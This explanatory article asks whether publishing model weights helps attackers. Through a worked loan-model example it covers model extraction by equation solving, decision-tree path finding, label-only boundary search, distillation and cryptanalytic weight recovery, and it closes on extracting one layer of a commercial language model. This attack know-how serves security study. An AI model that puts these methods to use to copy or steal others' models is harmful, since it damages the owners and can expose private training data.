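# Do transparent model parameters make machine-learning systems easier to attack?

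## What does it mean for a model to be transparent, and what does an attacker want from it?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a loan application, an email or a photograph, into an output, such as a credit score, a spam warning or a label. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine its output for each input. Anyone who has the parameters and the formula that uses them can run the model on their own computer. Some developers publish the parameters, while others treat them as trade secrets and let customers send inputs and read the outputs.

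The field of adversarial machine learning studies how people attack machine-learning systems. By 2004, spammers were getting past simple filters by adding words that the filters associated with legitimate mail. The basic worry about publishing a filter's weights is that spammers can use them to choose which words to add. How much publication helps an attacker depends on what the developer discloses and what the attacker wants.

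### A loan model with four parameters

Suppose a lender looks at three facts about each applicant: income, debt and years in the current job. It converts each to standardised units, so that 0 means the average applicant and 1 means one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average. Its model is

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in job − 1

and the lender approves the loan if the score is above 0. The parameters are 2, −3, 1 and −1. The first three are weights on the features, as the input quantities are called, and the last is a constant that sets how strict the lender is overall.

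Training produces these numbers from records of past borrowers, each labeled with whether the borrower repaid. An algorithm starts with arbitrary parameter values, then repeatedly measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed and prediction is arithmetic. An applicant with income 1, debt 0.5 and years in job 0 gets a score of 2 − 1.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which means a refusal. Many services report a probability instead of a raw score. Logistic regression, a standard method for models of this form, computes it as 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives about 0.38 for this applicant.

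The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes. Here it is (2, −3, 1), so one more unit of debt lowers the score by three points. In a linear model like this one, the gradient is the parameters without the constant, and it is the same for every applicant. The refused applicant can use it to work out how to get the score above 0. Slightly more than 0.5 extra units of job tenure would be enough, as would slightly more than 0.25 extra units of income, or a cut of only 0.17 in debt.

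Neural networks combine many such scores. Each unit in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, just as the loan model does. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then passes the result on if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The cut-off at 0 puts bends in the function. For example, if the lender subtracted a further 2 × max(0, debt − 1) from the score, each unit of debt would lower the score by three points up to a debt of 1 and by five points beyond it. A large ReLU network has many regions separated by such bends. Within each region it behaves like a linear model with a single gradient, and the gradient jumps at the borders. A computer that has the parameters can compute the gradient at any chosen input in a single pass back through the layers, even though the whole function is too complex to take in at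 a glance.

### Three kinds of transparency

People call a model transparent when its parameters are public, when a person can follow its decision rule, or when its outputs come with explanations. These are separate properties, and each matters to an attacker in a different way.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters are public, but little else about it is. It is an open-weight model, which anyone has been able to download since November 2026 from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active in any one computation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A person reading one parameter per second would need roughly 89,000 years to read them all, and would still not understand the model. An attacker can use them anyway, because software can compute gradients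 from trillions of parameters by the same rules that it would apply to the lender's four.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole decision rule. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used the word "interpretability" without agreeing on its meaning. He proposed a strict test called simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan model passes easily. Lipton added that no type of model passes automatically, since a linear model with thousands of features or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers still apply the test, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them.

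A model can be simple enough to understand and still be kept from the public. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that "black box" can mean either a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Her example of the second is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. From its documentation, she judges that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner released it. That stretches Lipton's test somewhat, because the score uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares COMPAS with a published rule list that an algorithm learned from Florida data. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Its error rates on that data are similar to those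 of COMPAS.

Explanations are information about why a model gave a particular output, released along with that output. A lender running a secret neural network can still tell a refused applicant that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt, to use Rudin's example. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby input that would have changed the outcome. The applicant sees no parameters and could not reconstruct the rule, but now knows one more fact about it. Conversely, if the lender with the four-parameter model keeps it on a private server and answers only "approved" or "refused", its model is interpretable but unpublished and unexplained.

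An explanation can match a model's outputs and still misstate how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model actually produced its output, so an applicant learns the real reason for a decision only if the explanation is faithful. An explanation is useful to an attacker if it narrows down what the model computes, and some explanation methods reveal the gradient itself.

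### What the attacker wants

One aim is model extraction, which means building a copy of the model, or recovering its parameters, from its responses to queries (inputs sent to see what the model returns). The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave three reasons to copy a model. The simplest is to save money. Google at the time let model owners charge other users for queries, with a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000, and a customer with a copy could stop paying. The other two are to obtain training data and to evade a detector, and in both cases the copy is used for a further attack.

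A second aim is to make the model give wrong answers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes an image network that correctly labels a photograph "tiger cat" but labels it "bus" after a change to the pixels that a person would hardly notice.

With loans, it is harder to distinguish an attack from ordinary good conduct. An applicant who pays off some debt has improved their score honestly. Lipton describes a less innocent way to improve a score, using the US credit-scoring firm FICO as his example. According to a 2011 company report that he cites, FICO trained its models with logistic regression, partly because the method is interpretable. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the features, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.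 Rudin argues that a system people can game was probably badly designed, because a better credit score should mean a better borrower. That argument holds for debt itself but not for the debt ratio, which can improve without any change in the borrower's ability to repay, and a lender cannot always find features that avoid this problem.

The remaining aim is to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. The answer alone can be damaging. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where taking part reveals the diagnosis. Sometimes the parameters contain the data itself. Tramèr and colleagues found that kernel logistic regression models store actual training points, so anyone who copies the model also gets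 those points.

Vassilev and colleagues, writing for the US standards agency NIST, sort attacks differently, grouping both copying and data exposure under "privacy" and adding attacks on availability, which slow a service down or stop it working. They also cover poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Attackers poison training data before there are finished parameters to publish, so this kind of poisoning has less bearing on whether publishing them is a mistake.

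### How much the attacker can see

White-box access means that the attacker has the parameters and can compute anything the model computes. Black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. There are several steps between full knowledge and none, and for the refused applicant above they look like this:

| Access | What the attacker gets | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
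| Full parameters | Every number in the model | 2, −3, 1 and −1 |
| Gradients | Rates of change at chosen inputs | (2, −3, 1) |
| Scores | A number in reply to each query | −0.5, or a probability of 0.38 |
| Labels | The bare decision | "Refused" |
| No contact | Similar data or a similar model, and no replies from the target | Another lender's loan records |

Adjacent levels of access can give an attacker similar information. Brendel and colleagues observe that score-based attacks use the model's replies to estimate the gradient numerically. If the applicant's debt rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the lender's score falls from −0.5 to −0.8, dividing the change in score by the change in debt gives −3, the same rate a white-box attacker could read directly. This takes a few queries with three features. An image has a feature for every pixel, so the same method needs far more queries, and *Benchmarking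 Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore treats a query limit as part of the attacker's situation. An attacker learns even less from labels than from scores, because a label changes only when the input crosses the line between refusal and approval.

On the bottom rung, the attacker works with a surrogate, a model trained or chosen to stand in for the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on the surrogate and then tries them on the real system. This often works because different models tend to share weaknesses. But Brendel and colleagues point out that it requires information about the training data, which an attacker who only reads the target's output labels doesn't need. The ladder ranks attacks by how much contact the attacker has with the target, which does not always match how difficult they are.

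The owner of a secret model chooses how much access outsiders get. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that real applications rarely reveal scores. A year earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had found that four of the five commercial and open-source prediction services they examined returned scores along with the label. Both can be right, since the owners of a car's vision system and a paid prediction service have different reasons to reveal scores.

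Definitions of white-box access also vary. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and call partial knowledge "gray-box". By their definition, someone who downloads a model's weights without its training data has gray-box access. The definition that requires only the parameters fits the question of publication better, because parameters are what a developer publishes.

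### Why publication makes copying pointless

Model extraction threatens only models whose owners keep them secret, because anyone can download a published model. Every scenario that Tramèr and colleagues list assumes "secrecy of the ML model in use". A study showing that a model is easy to copy is therefore evidence about how well secrecy works, but it does not show that publishing the model would be dangerous.

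Extraction matters for the other two aims because it gives the attacker more access to the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as often a step toward other attacks, since an attacker who learns the weights can then use white-box methods. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, likewise trace paths from a successful extraction to the recovery of training data and to adversarial examples. A rival who works out the lender's parameters (2, −3, 1 and −1) from queries knows as much about the model as if the lender had published them. But a rival with an imperfect copy has white-box access only to the copy, so whatever they find still has to carry over to the lender's real model.

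The added risk of publishing a model's parameters is the difference between what an attacker can do with them and without them. That difference may be slight when queries are cheap and the model is small, because the attacker may be able to recover the parameters from the model's outputs. An interpretable model's parameters are especially easy to recover, because a rule short enough for a person to follow usually contains few numbers. Cryptographers routinely plan for attackers who know how a system works, following Kerckhoffs's principle that it should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

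## How can a model be copied from its answers alone?

Suppose the lender keeps its four-parameter loan model on a private server but lets customers submit made-up applicants and see the probability the model computes for each. A rival can then recover the whole model with only four queries. The first applicant is average in every feature, and each of the other three is one unit above average in only one feature, a different one each time.

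| Income | Debt | Years in job | Probability returned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The rival gets the last column by running the logistic formula backwards: score = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability and ln is the natural logarithm. The average applicant's features are all 0, so that applicant's score is the constant, −1. One unit of income raises the score from −1 to 1, so the weight on income is 2. The same subtraction gives −3 for debt and 1 for years in job. Even if the lender rounded its probabilities to two decimals, as the table does, the rival would get weights of about 1.99, −2.90 and 0.99, and a constant of about −0.99.

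Tramèr and colleagues call this attack equation solving. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each reply gives the attacker one linear equation in them, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation follows from the others. Random inputs almost always meet that condition, and the attacker can send them all in one batch. On six two-class data sets, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries needed does not depend on the size of the training set.

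The same team tried the attack on live commercial services, using models they had trained in their own accounts in place of a victim's. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction. Copying a model that recognises handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and $0.07. Copying a model that predicts income took 1,485 queries and $0.15, partly because Amazon sorted numeric inputs into bins and the attackers first had to find their edges.

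With more than two classes, or with a hidden layer, the equations stop being linear. The attacker then starts from arbitrary parameters and adjusts them until the copy's probabilities match the replies, which is ordinary training with the target's outputs as the labels. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%. (Recovering a network's exact weights takes other methods, which exploit the bends in its function.)

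### Finding the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree sorts each input through a series of tests until it reaches a labelled endpoint, called a leaf. The output jumps from one value to another, so there are no smooth equations to solve. Suppose the lender used a tree that refuses anyone with debt above 0.6, approves the rest if their income is above −0.2, and otherwise refuses them. Suppose also that the service reports a confidence value of 0.93 for the first leaf, 0.88 for the second and 0.71 for the third.

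The rival submits an applicant with income 1 and debt 0, and gets an approval with confidence 0.88. Raising the debt to 3 produces a refusal with confidence 0.93, so a cut-off lies between 0 and 3. The rival locates it at 0.6 by repeatedly halving the interval. Lowering the income instead produces a refusal with confidence 0.71, and the same search locates the income cut-off at −0.2. The rival repeats this from each new leaf until no new leaves appear. The rival can tell the two refusing leaves apart only because their confidence values differ.

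Tramèr and colleagues used this path-finding attack on BigML, a service that let owners charge for access to their trees. Copying a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries. Leaving some features blank cut this to 1,150, because BigML answered incomplete queries from partway down the tree, which revealed its structure layer by layer. Blank features also helped when leaves shared a name tag. For one tree with 193 leaves but only 28 distinct tags, the basic attack produced a copy that agreed with the original on 92% of test inputs, while the attack with incomplete queries produced a perfect copy.

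The attack depends on what the service returns. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, point out that very few extraction attacks guarantee an exact copy, and those that do often need strong assumptions, such as a reply that identifies the leaf of the decision tree. *TrEEStealer* (2026) lists only three earlier works on extracting trees through queries. One of them does not need leaf identifiers, but it uses even more queries for a slight gain in accuracy.

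### When the service returns only labels

If the lender answers only "approved" or "refused", the rival has to search for the boundary between the two. The average applicant is refused and an applicant with income 1 is approved, so the boundary lies between them. Halving the gap ten times locates it to within a thousandth, at income 0.5. Similar searches on debt and years in job find it at −0.33 and 1.

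The score is 0 on the boundary, so 0.5 times the income weight plus the constant equals 0, and the income weight must be −2 times the constant. By the same reasoning, the debt weight is 3 times the constant and the job weight is −1 times the constant. The lender refused the average applicant, so the constant must be negative. Setting it to −1 gives the lender's parameters, but −2 would work equally well, since doubling every parameter changes the probabilities without changing any decision. The rival has used about thirty queries instead of four, and has a copy that makes the same decisions but cannot reproduce the probabilities.

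Lowd and Meek published this method for linear models in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues ran it on their two-class models, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. They needed fewer queries with active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labeled. They queried some random inputs, trained a copy on the labels, queried the inputs the copy was least certain about, and retrained. After 827 queries on average, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs.

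Some theory supports active learning for simple models. According to *ALDEN* (2026), Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) that querying where the learner is uncertain can sharply cut the number of queries for linear classifiers and decision trees. In the 2016 experiments on neural networks, choosing queries strategically gave little benefit over choosing them at random, and reaching 99.2% agreement on test data took 108,200 labels per model.

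### Training a copy of a larger model

Attackers who target a network with millions of parameters usually train a surrogate model on its answers and accept an approximate copy. Developers of language models call training on another model's outputs "distillation". The procedure is much the same as it was a decade ago. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) describes attacks in which the attacker gets the target's labels for a small set of natural inputs, trains the surrogate on them, generates new inputs from the old ones, and repeats the process until reaching the query limit.

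The quality of a copy depends on what the attacker wants it for. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, which is how often the copy is right, from fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original model. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses a reliable borrower. A rival lender would prefer a copy that approves this borrower, while someone looking for ways to fool the lender needs a copy that makes the same mistake.

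A few hundred queries can be enough to build an accurate copy if the attacker already has suitable unlabeled data. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the training images, but not the labels, from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. Using a training method that also learns from unlabeled images, the attacker needed only 250 labels from the target to build a copy that was right 88.0% of the time. Ordinary training with 4,000 labels reached 86.5% accuracy, and the target itself was 95.8% accurate.

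A harder test used a target that was trained on a billion Instagram images and scored 84.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. The attacker queried it with about 130,000 ImageNet pictures, and the best copy reached 64.5%. The same training with ImageNet's own free labels instead of the target's answers reached 62.5%. The answers therefore added two percentage points, and the copy did not learn most of what the target had learned from the billion images.

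That result fits the argument in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) that an attacker with good data mostly uses the target as a labeling service, and not always the cheapest one. In the paper's experiments, access to data like the target's training data mattered more than how the attacker chose queries. Attackers without such data can use unrelated public images or synthetic ones. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes data-free attacks such as MAZE, which trains a generator alongside the surrogate to turn random noise into queries.

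Copying a model by starting from noise instead of real data is expensive. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labeling all of CIFAR-10 commercially would cost $2,000 to $2,400. One data-free attack needs 20 million queries, so it would be cheaper than labeling only if each query cost less than $0.00012. At Google's 2016 minimum price, the queries would cost $10,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the practical threat of extraction.

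### Which advantages matter to the attacker

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers as targets and made 180 copies of each, using only the labels it returned. The copies varied in network design, source of images, number of queries (from 1,000 to 45,000) and method of choosing the queries.

The source of the images made a large difference. With 45,000 queries against one of the targets, a copy trained on the target's own training images reached 93.4% fidelity. Images of the same ten categories from another collection gave 89.6%, and artificial images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, gave 77.3%. Active learning recovered some of the lost fidelity. A copy trained on 10,000 artificial images chosen with it reached 78.6%, compared with 73.4% for 10,000 chosen at random.

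Earlier data-free attacks used millions of queries, and the best of those that saw only labels reached 88% accuracy with 8 million. At Google's old minimum price, 10,000 queries would cost $5. An attack that relies on Stable Diffusion is only loosely "data-free", because Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous collection of real pictures. It gives the attacker the knowledge that Shafran and colleagues consider decisive. Anyone can now get that knowledge the same way for everyday photographs, though perhaps not for medical scans or a bank's loan records.

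Knowing the target's design mattered less than earlier work had suggested. After 1,000 queries with original images to SimpleNet, the smallest target network, a copy with the same design agreed with it only 50% of the time, while a copy with a different design, ResNet-18, agreed 81% of the time. Unlike the SimpleNet copy, the ResNet copy started training from weights that already worked on ImageNet, which probably explains most of the gap.

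The more accurate the target was, the more faithfully it could be copied. The three targets were right on 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1% of test images, and copies of the same design reached 90.6%, 93.5% and 96.8% fidelity. The copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes. Correct answers are easier to copy because the attacker's data already points toward them, whereas many mistakes arise by chance in a single training run. Fidelity can exceed the target's accuracy, though Oliynyk and colleagues call that accuracy a limiting factor. One of their copies of SimpleNet had fidelity slightly above SimpleNet's accuracy, and Jagielski and colleagues report 93.4% fidelity to a model that was right about 90% of the time.

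### Why simple models cost least to copy

Interpretable models have few numbers to recover. They also tend to have few interactions between features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists this among the properties that make a model easy to inspect. For each extra feature in the loan model, the rival needs one more query if the lender returns probabilities, and about ten more if it returns labels.

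In a linear model, the reply about any one applicant gives information about all the others. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a straight boundary through the origin, which an attacker can determine from two points. The owner can add bends to the boundary in regions where no ordinary inputs fall, so that the model treats ordinary inputs exactly as before. An attacker who doesn't know where those regions are may then have to estimate nine parameters from at least ten points.

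Attackers also benefit because interpretable models come in a few standard forms. An attacker who doesn't know which form the owner used can try each on the same set of replies and keep the one that fits. Tramèr and colleagues did this with Amazon's service, whose documentation left out details such as how it handled missing inputs. If a short formula reproduces a few dozen extra replies to many decimal places, the attacker can be fairly sure it is right, which isn't possible with a trained copy of a large network.

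A readable model can still take many queries to copy. A tree with only two features can divide its inputs like a chessboard, and the attacker then needs at least one query for every square, as Khouna and colleagues note. The attacks that need few queries also assume that the attacker can submit any input. A rival who had to find a real applicant for each query would have a much harder time copying the loan model, especially if the model returned only labels.

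### Where a good copy goes wrong

A copy can match the original on ordinary inputs and still be wrong elsewhere, because the replies constrain it only near the inputs the attacker queried. Suppose the lender's model includes the extra penalty from the earlier example, 2 × max(0, debt − 1), which applies only to debts above 1. None of the rival's four queries goes above 1, so the answers are the same as before and the rival never learns of the penalty. An applicant with income 3, debt 1.5 and average job tenure then scores 0.5 on the copy and −0.5 on the original. Few applicants are like this, so a test on typical ones would show nearly perfect fidelity.

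Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on a network that sorts pictures of clothing. They gave the attacker the target's exact training set and procedure, and changed only the random choices made during training. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of normal test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of images made of random pixels. When they also fixed the random choices, leaving only tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic, agreement on normal images was still at most 93.7%.

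Attackers can misjudge their own copies for the same reason. When Oliynyk and colleagues tested a copy on artificial images like those it had learned from, it appeared to have 92.9% fidelity, but on real photographs the figure was 77.3%. In the BigML experiments, the copy of a spam-filtering tree agreed with the original on all of the random inputs but on only 87% of real emails, presumably because real emails occupy a small part of the input space that random inputs seldom hit.

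How much these gaps matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who only wants to stop paying for predictions can ignore gaps on random pixels. Evading a detector may not require a close match. Tramèr and colleagues cite 2016 work by Papernot and colleagues in which adversarial examples built on copies with only about 80% fidelity fooled the original with high probability.

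## Can a neural network's exact parameters be recovered from outside?

Cryptographers have tried to recover a network's exact weights rather than an approximate copy. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) argued that this is a code-breaking problem. A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data in a series of rounds. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to keep its key secret even from an attacker who can encrypt any message and study the result. A neural network's secret weights are like the key, its layers resemble the rounds, and its customers choose the inputs, as the attacker does. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand this kind of attack, but network designers aim for accuracy and seldom think about it.

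Networks also have a weakness that ciphers lack. A small change to a ReLU network's input usually stays within one linear region, where the attacker can measure the slope. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) note in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that changing even a single bit of a cipher's input greatly alters its internal computation.

### Reading the weights from the bends

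Suppose the lender switches to a tiny network that looks only at income and debt:

score = 2 × max(0, income + 2) − 4 × max(0, debt − 0.5 × income − 1) − 3

Each "max" is a ReLU unit. The rival knows that there is one layer with two units but doesn't know any of the numbers. The service returns exact scores.

The rival first looks for a bend in the score. With income fixed at 0, the score stays at 1 as debt rises to 1, then falls by four points per unit of debt. The rival finds this bend, at debt 1, by repeatedly halving an interval and comparing the slopes at its two ends.

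Next, the rival measures the gradient on both sides of the bend and gets (2, 0) just below it and (4, −4) just above. The other unit contributes equally on both sides, so the difference, (2, −4), comes entirely from the unit that switched on or off. This difference equals that unit's weights multiplied by the weight the output layer gives the unit. The rival can't separate the two factors, but now knows that the unit's income weight is −0.5 times its debt weight. Setting the debt weight to 1 makes the income weight −0.5. The unit's weighted sum must be 0 at the bend, so its constant is −1.

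The sign is still uncertain, because a unit that computed max(0, 0.5 × income − debt + 1) could produce the same bend but would be on where the first version is off. The rival varies the debt across the bend and holds income fixed, which keeps the other unit's output constant. Lowering the debt from 1 doesn't change the score, so the unit must be off on that side, and the first version is right.

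After doing the same for the other unit, the rival can compute both units' outputs for any applicant. The score is a linear formula in those two outputs, so three more queries give the remaining numbers. In a deeper network, the attacker treats the recovered layer's outputs as the new inputs and repeats the process on the next layer.

The rival could also have set the debt weight to 2, which would make the unit's weights −1 and 2 and its constant −2. The unit's output would then be twice as large, the output layer's weight would be −2 instead of −4, and every score would be the same. Listing the two units in the opposite order would not change the scores either. Queries therefore cannot reveal which of these versions the owner has stored. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) describes both the rescaling and the reordering for ReLU networks in general.

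Attackers therefore aim for a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original for every input. Since computers round numbers, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov allow some tolerance. Two models are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the set. This standard is stricter than fidelity, which compares only the models' final answers. If ε and δ are both 0, the copy also has the same gradients as the original.

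### Going deeper

If the network has several layers, the attacker can't tell at first which layer caused a bend. A first-layer unit shows the same weight ratios wherever the attacker crosses its bend, but a deeper unit's apparent ratios vary because the layers before it are in different states. The attacker therefore collects many bends and keeps the ratios that recur, which belong to first-layer units. For deeper layers, about half of the previous layer's units are off at any given input, so the attacker learns nothing there about the weights attached to them and has to combine partial answers from several bends of the same unit.

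Rounding errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one in a million in the first layer can become one in ten thousand in the second, which may be enough to ruin the recovery of the third. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov added a step that refines each recovered layer before the attack moves to the next. They also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture (the number and size of the layers), can submit any numbers as input, and sees the target's raw scores, computed in 64-bit arithmetic (about 16 significant digits).

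Under these conditions, they copied a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, with a worst-case error of about 0.00000003. Milli and colleagues had earlier shown how to recover networks with one hidden layer when the attacker can see gradients.

Finding the signs was the slow part because the general method took time exponential in the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2023) presented a method that takes polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the network's size. The researchers demonstrated it on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million parameters.

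That figure overstates what an outsider could do. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that the experiments started with the weights already known up to sign. When Foerster and colleagues tested the whole procedure, recovering the weight ratios was the main obstacle, and the attack failed beyond the third layer.

Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. In deeper layers, the attacker often had too few independent equations to determine a unit's weights, and sometimes mistook a bend from a later layer for one from the layer under attack. After fixing both problems, they ran the attack from start to finish on two networks with eight hidden layers of only eight units each. Attacking the larger one, which classified CIFAR-10 images, took about 930 million queries and just under 20 hours. The attack failed at the seventh layer of a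 network with 16 units per layer.

Even the successful copies were incomplete. The CIFAR-10 copy contained 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output, but it had all the weights needed for only 73% of inputs. Nearly all of the network's weights are in its first layer, which connects 3,072 input values to eight units, so missing a few weights in later layers barely changes the percentage. One missing weight in the fourth layer was needed for 23% of inputs.

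### Following the boundary between labels

If the service returns only labels, the attacker can't see the slope of the score. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the first attack for this setting in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. The attack took several hours on a single processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. However, its running time is exponential, and Ito and colleagues say it works only on limited kinds of model.

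*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others, then introduced a polynomial-time method. As Ito and colleagues explain, the attacker finds a point where the label changes and then follows the boundary from there. The boundary is straight within each linear region and bends where a unit switches on or off. Two such bends from the same first-layer unit are enough to work out its weights up to scale and sign. The attacker then determines the sign, removes the layer and repeats the process on the next one.

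Ito and colleagues dispute that this takes polynomial time. The method must find a bend where each unit switches on or off, but some units almost never switch. Missing a unit that is always off is harmless, because it contributes nothing to the output. A unit that is always on affects every later layer, so if the attacker misses it, the error carries forward and can make the attack fail. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks on images of digits and clothing, and found that the chance of observing a switch in the units that switch least often fell exponentially with depth. The number of queries needed to observe one therefore rises exponentially.

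Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, who work with raw scores, are less worried. They argue that a unit that is always on acts as a fixed linear step, which the attacker can absorb into the last layer without identifying the unit. But in their own experiment, a unit that was almost always on caused trouble. It was active on 98% of inputs, and the missing fourth-layer weight belonged to it.

Ito and colleagues also offer a workaround that uses bends from the next layer to infer the effect of the units that rarely change state. The copy matches the original as long as those units stay in their usual state. The objection therefore counts against the claim that attackers can always recover exact parameters in polynomial time. It is less reassuring to the model's owner in practice, because the copy fails only on inputs that almost nobody will find.

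### Unknown architectures and image networks

Until recently, almost all of these attacks assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses trial and error instead. The attacker guesses that the first layer has one unit, then two, then three, and runs part of the attack each time. If the guess is too high by three, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. A second test uses the step that determines the signs, which gives a consistent answer only when the guess is right. Hiding the architecture therefore gives a small network of this type little protection.

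The main results with raw scores compare as follows:

| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | 1 of 128 units | 100,480 | 3 million | Full recovery |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023) | 8 of 256 units | 1.2 million | Not a full attack | Signs only |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) | 8 of 8 units | About 25,000 | 930 million | Accurate on 73% of inputs |
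| Shen and colleagues (2026) | 2 of 64 units | 55,050 | 8.4 million | Full recovery, architecture unknown |

Other researchers have extended the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and applies the same weights at every position. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), Liu, Ma and colleagues observe that the recovered weights are therefore nonzero only within small patches. The size of a patch gives the size of the grid, and the spacing between patches shows how far the grid moves at each step. Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, both from raw scores and from labels. For one small network with two convolutional layers, the whole attack took about 1.5 million queries and under three minutes. *Algebraic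 Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports a label-only attack on a version of LeNet-5, an early digit-recognition network, that runs several orders of magnitude faster than the earlier method.

Some of the 2026 experiments gave the attacker information that a real outsider would lack. For three of their networks, Shen and colleagues supplied the correct signs in the runs that relied on the zeros, although their other test recovered two of the three without this help. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) gave much more help. Its intended attacker sees only labels, but the program also read gradients, the outputs of hidden units and some of the true weights, so the paper calls the result "assisted extraction". Even so, the copies of two CIFAR-10 networks matched the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs. Copies of small synthetic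 networks matched on about 99% or more, but Biswas, Ojha and colleagues caution that a copy can match a network's labels without having its parameters.

### One layer of a commercial language model

These methods are far from working on large language models, but the models' makers have leaked some exact parameters. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is called the model's width. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of the open LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192.

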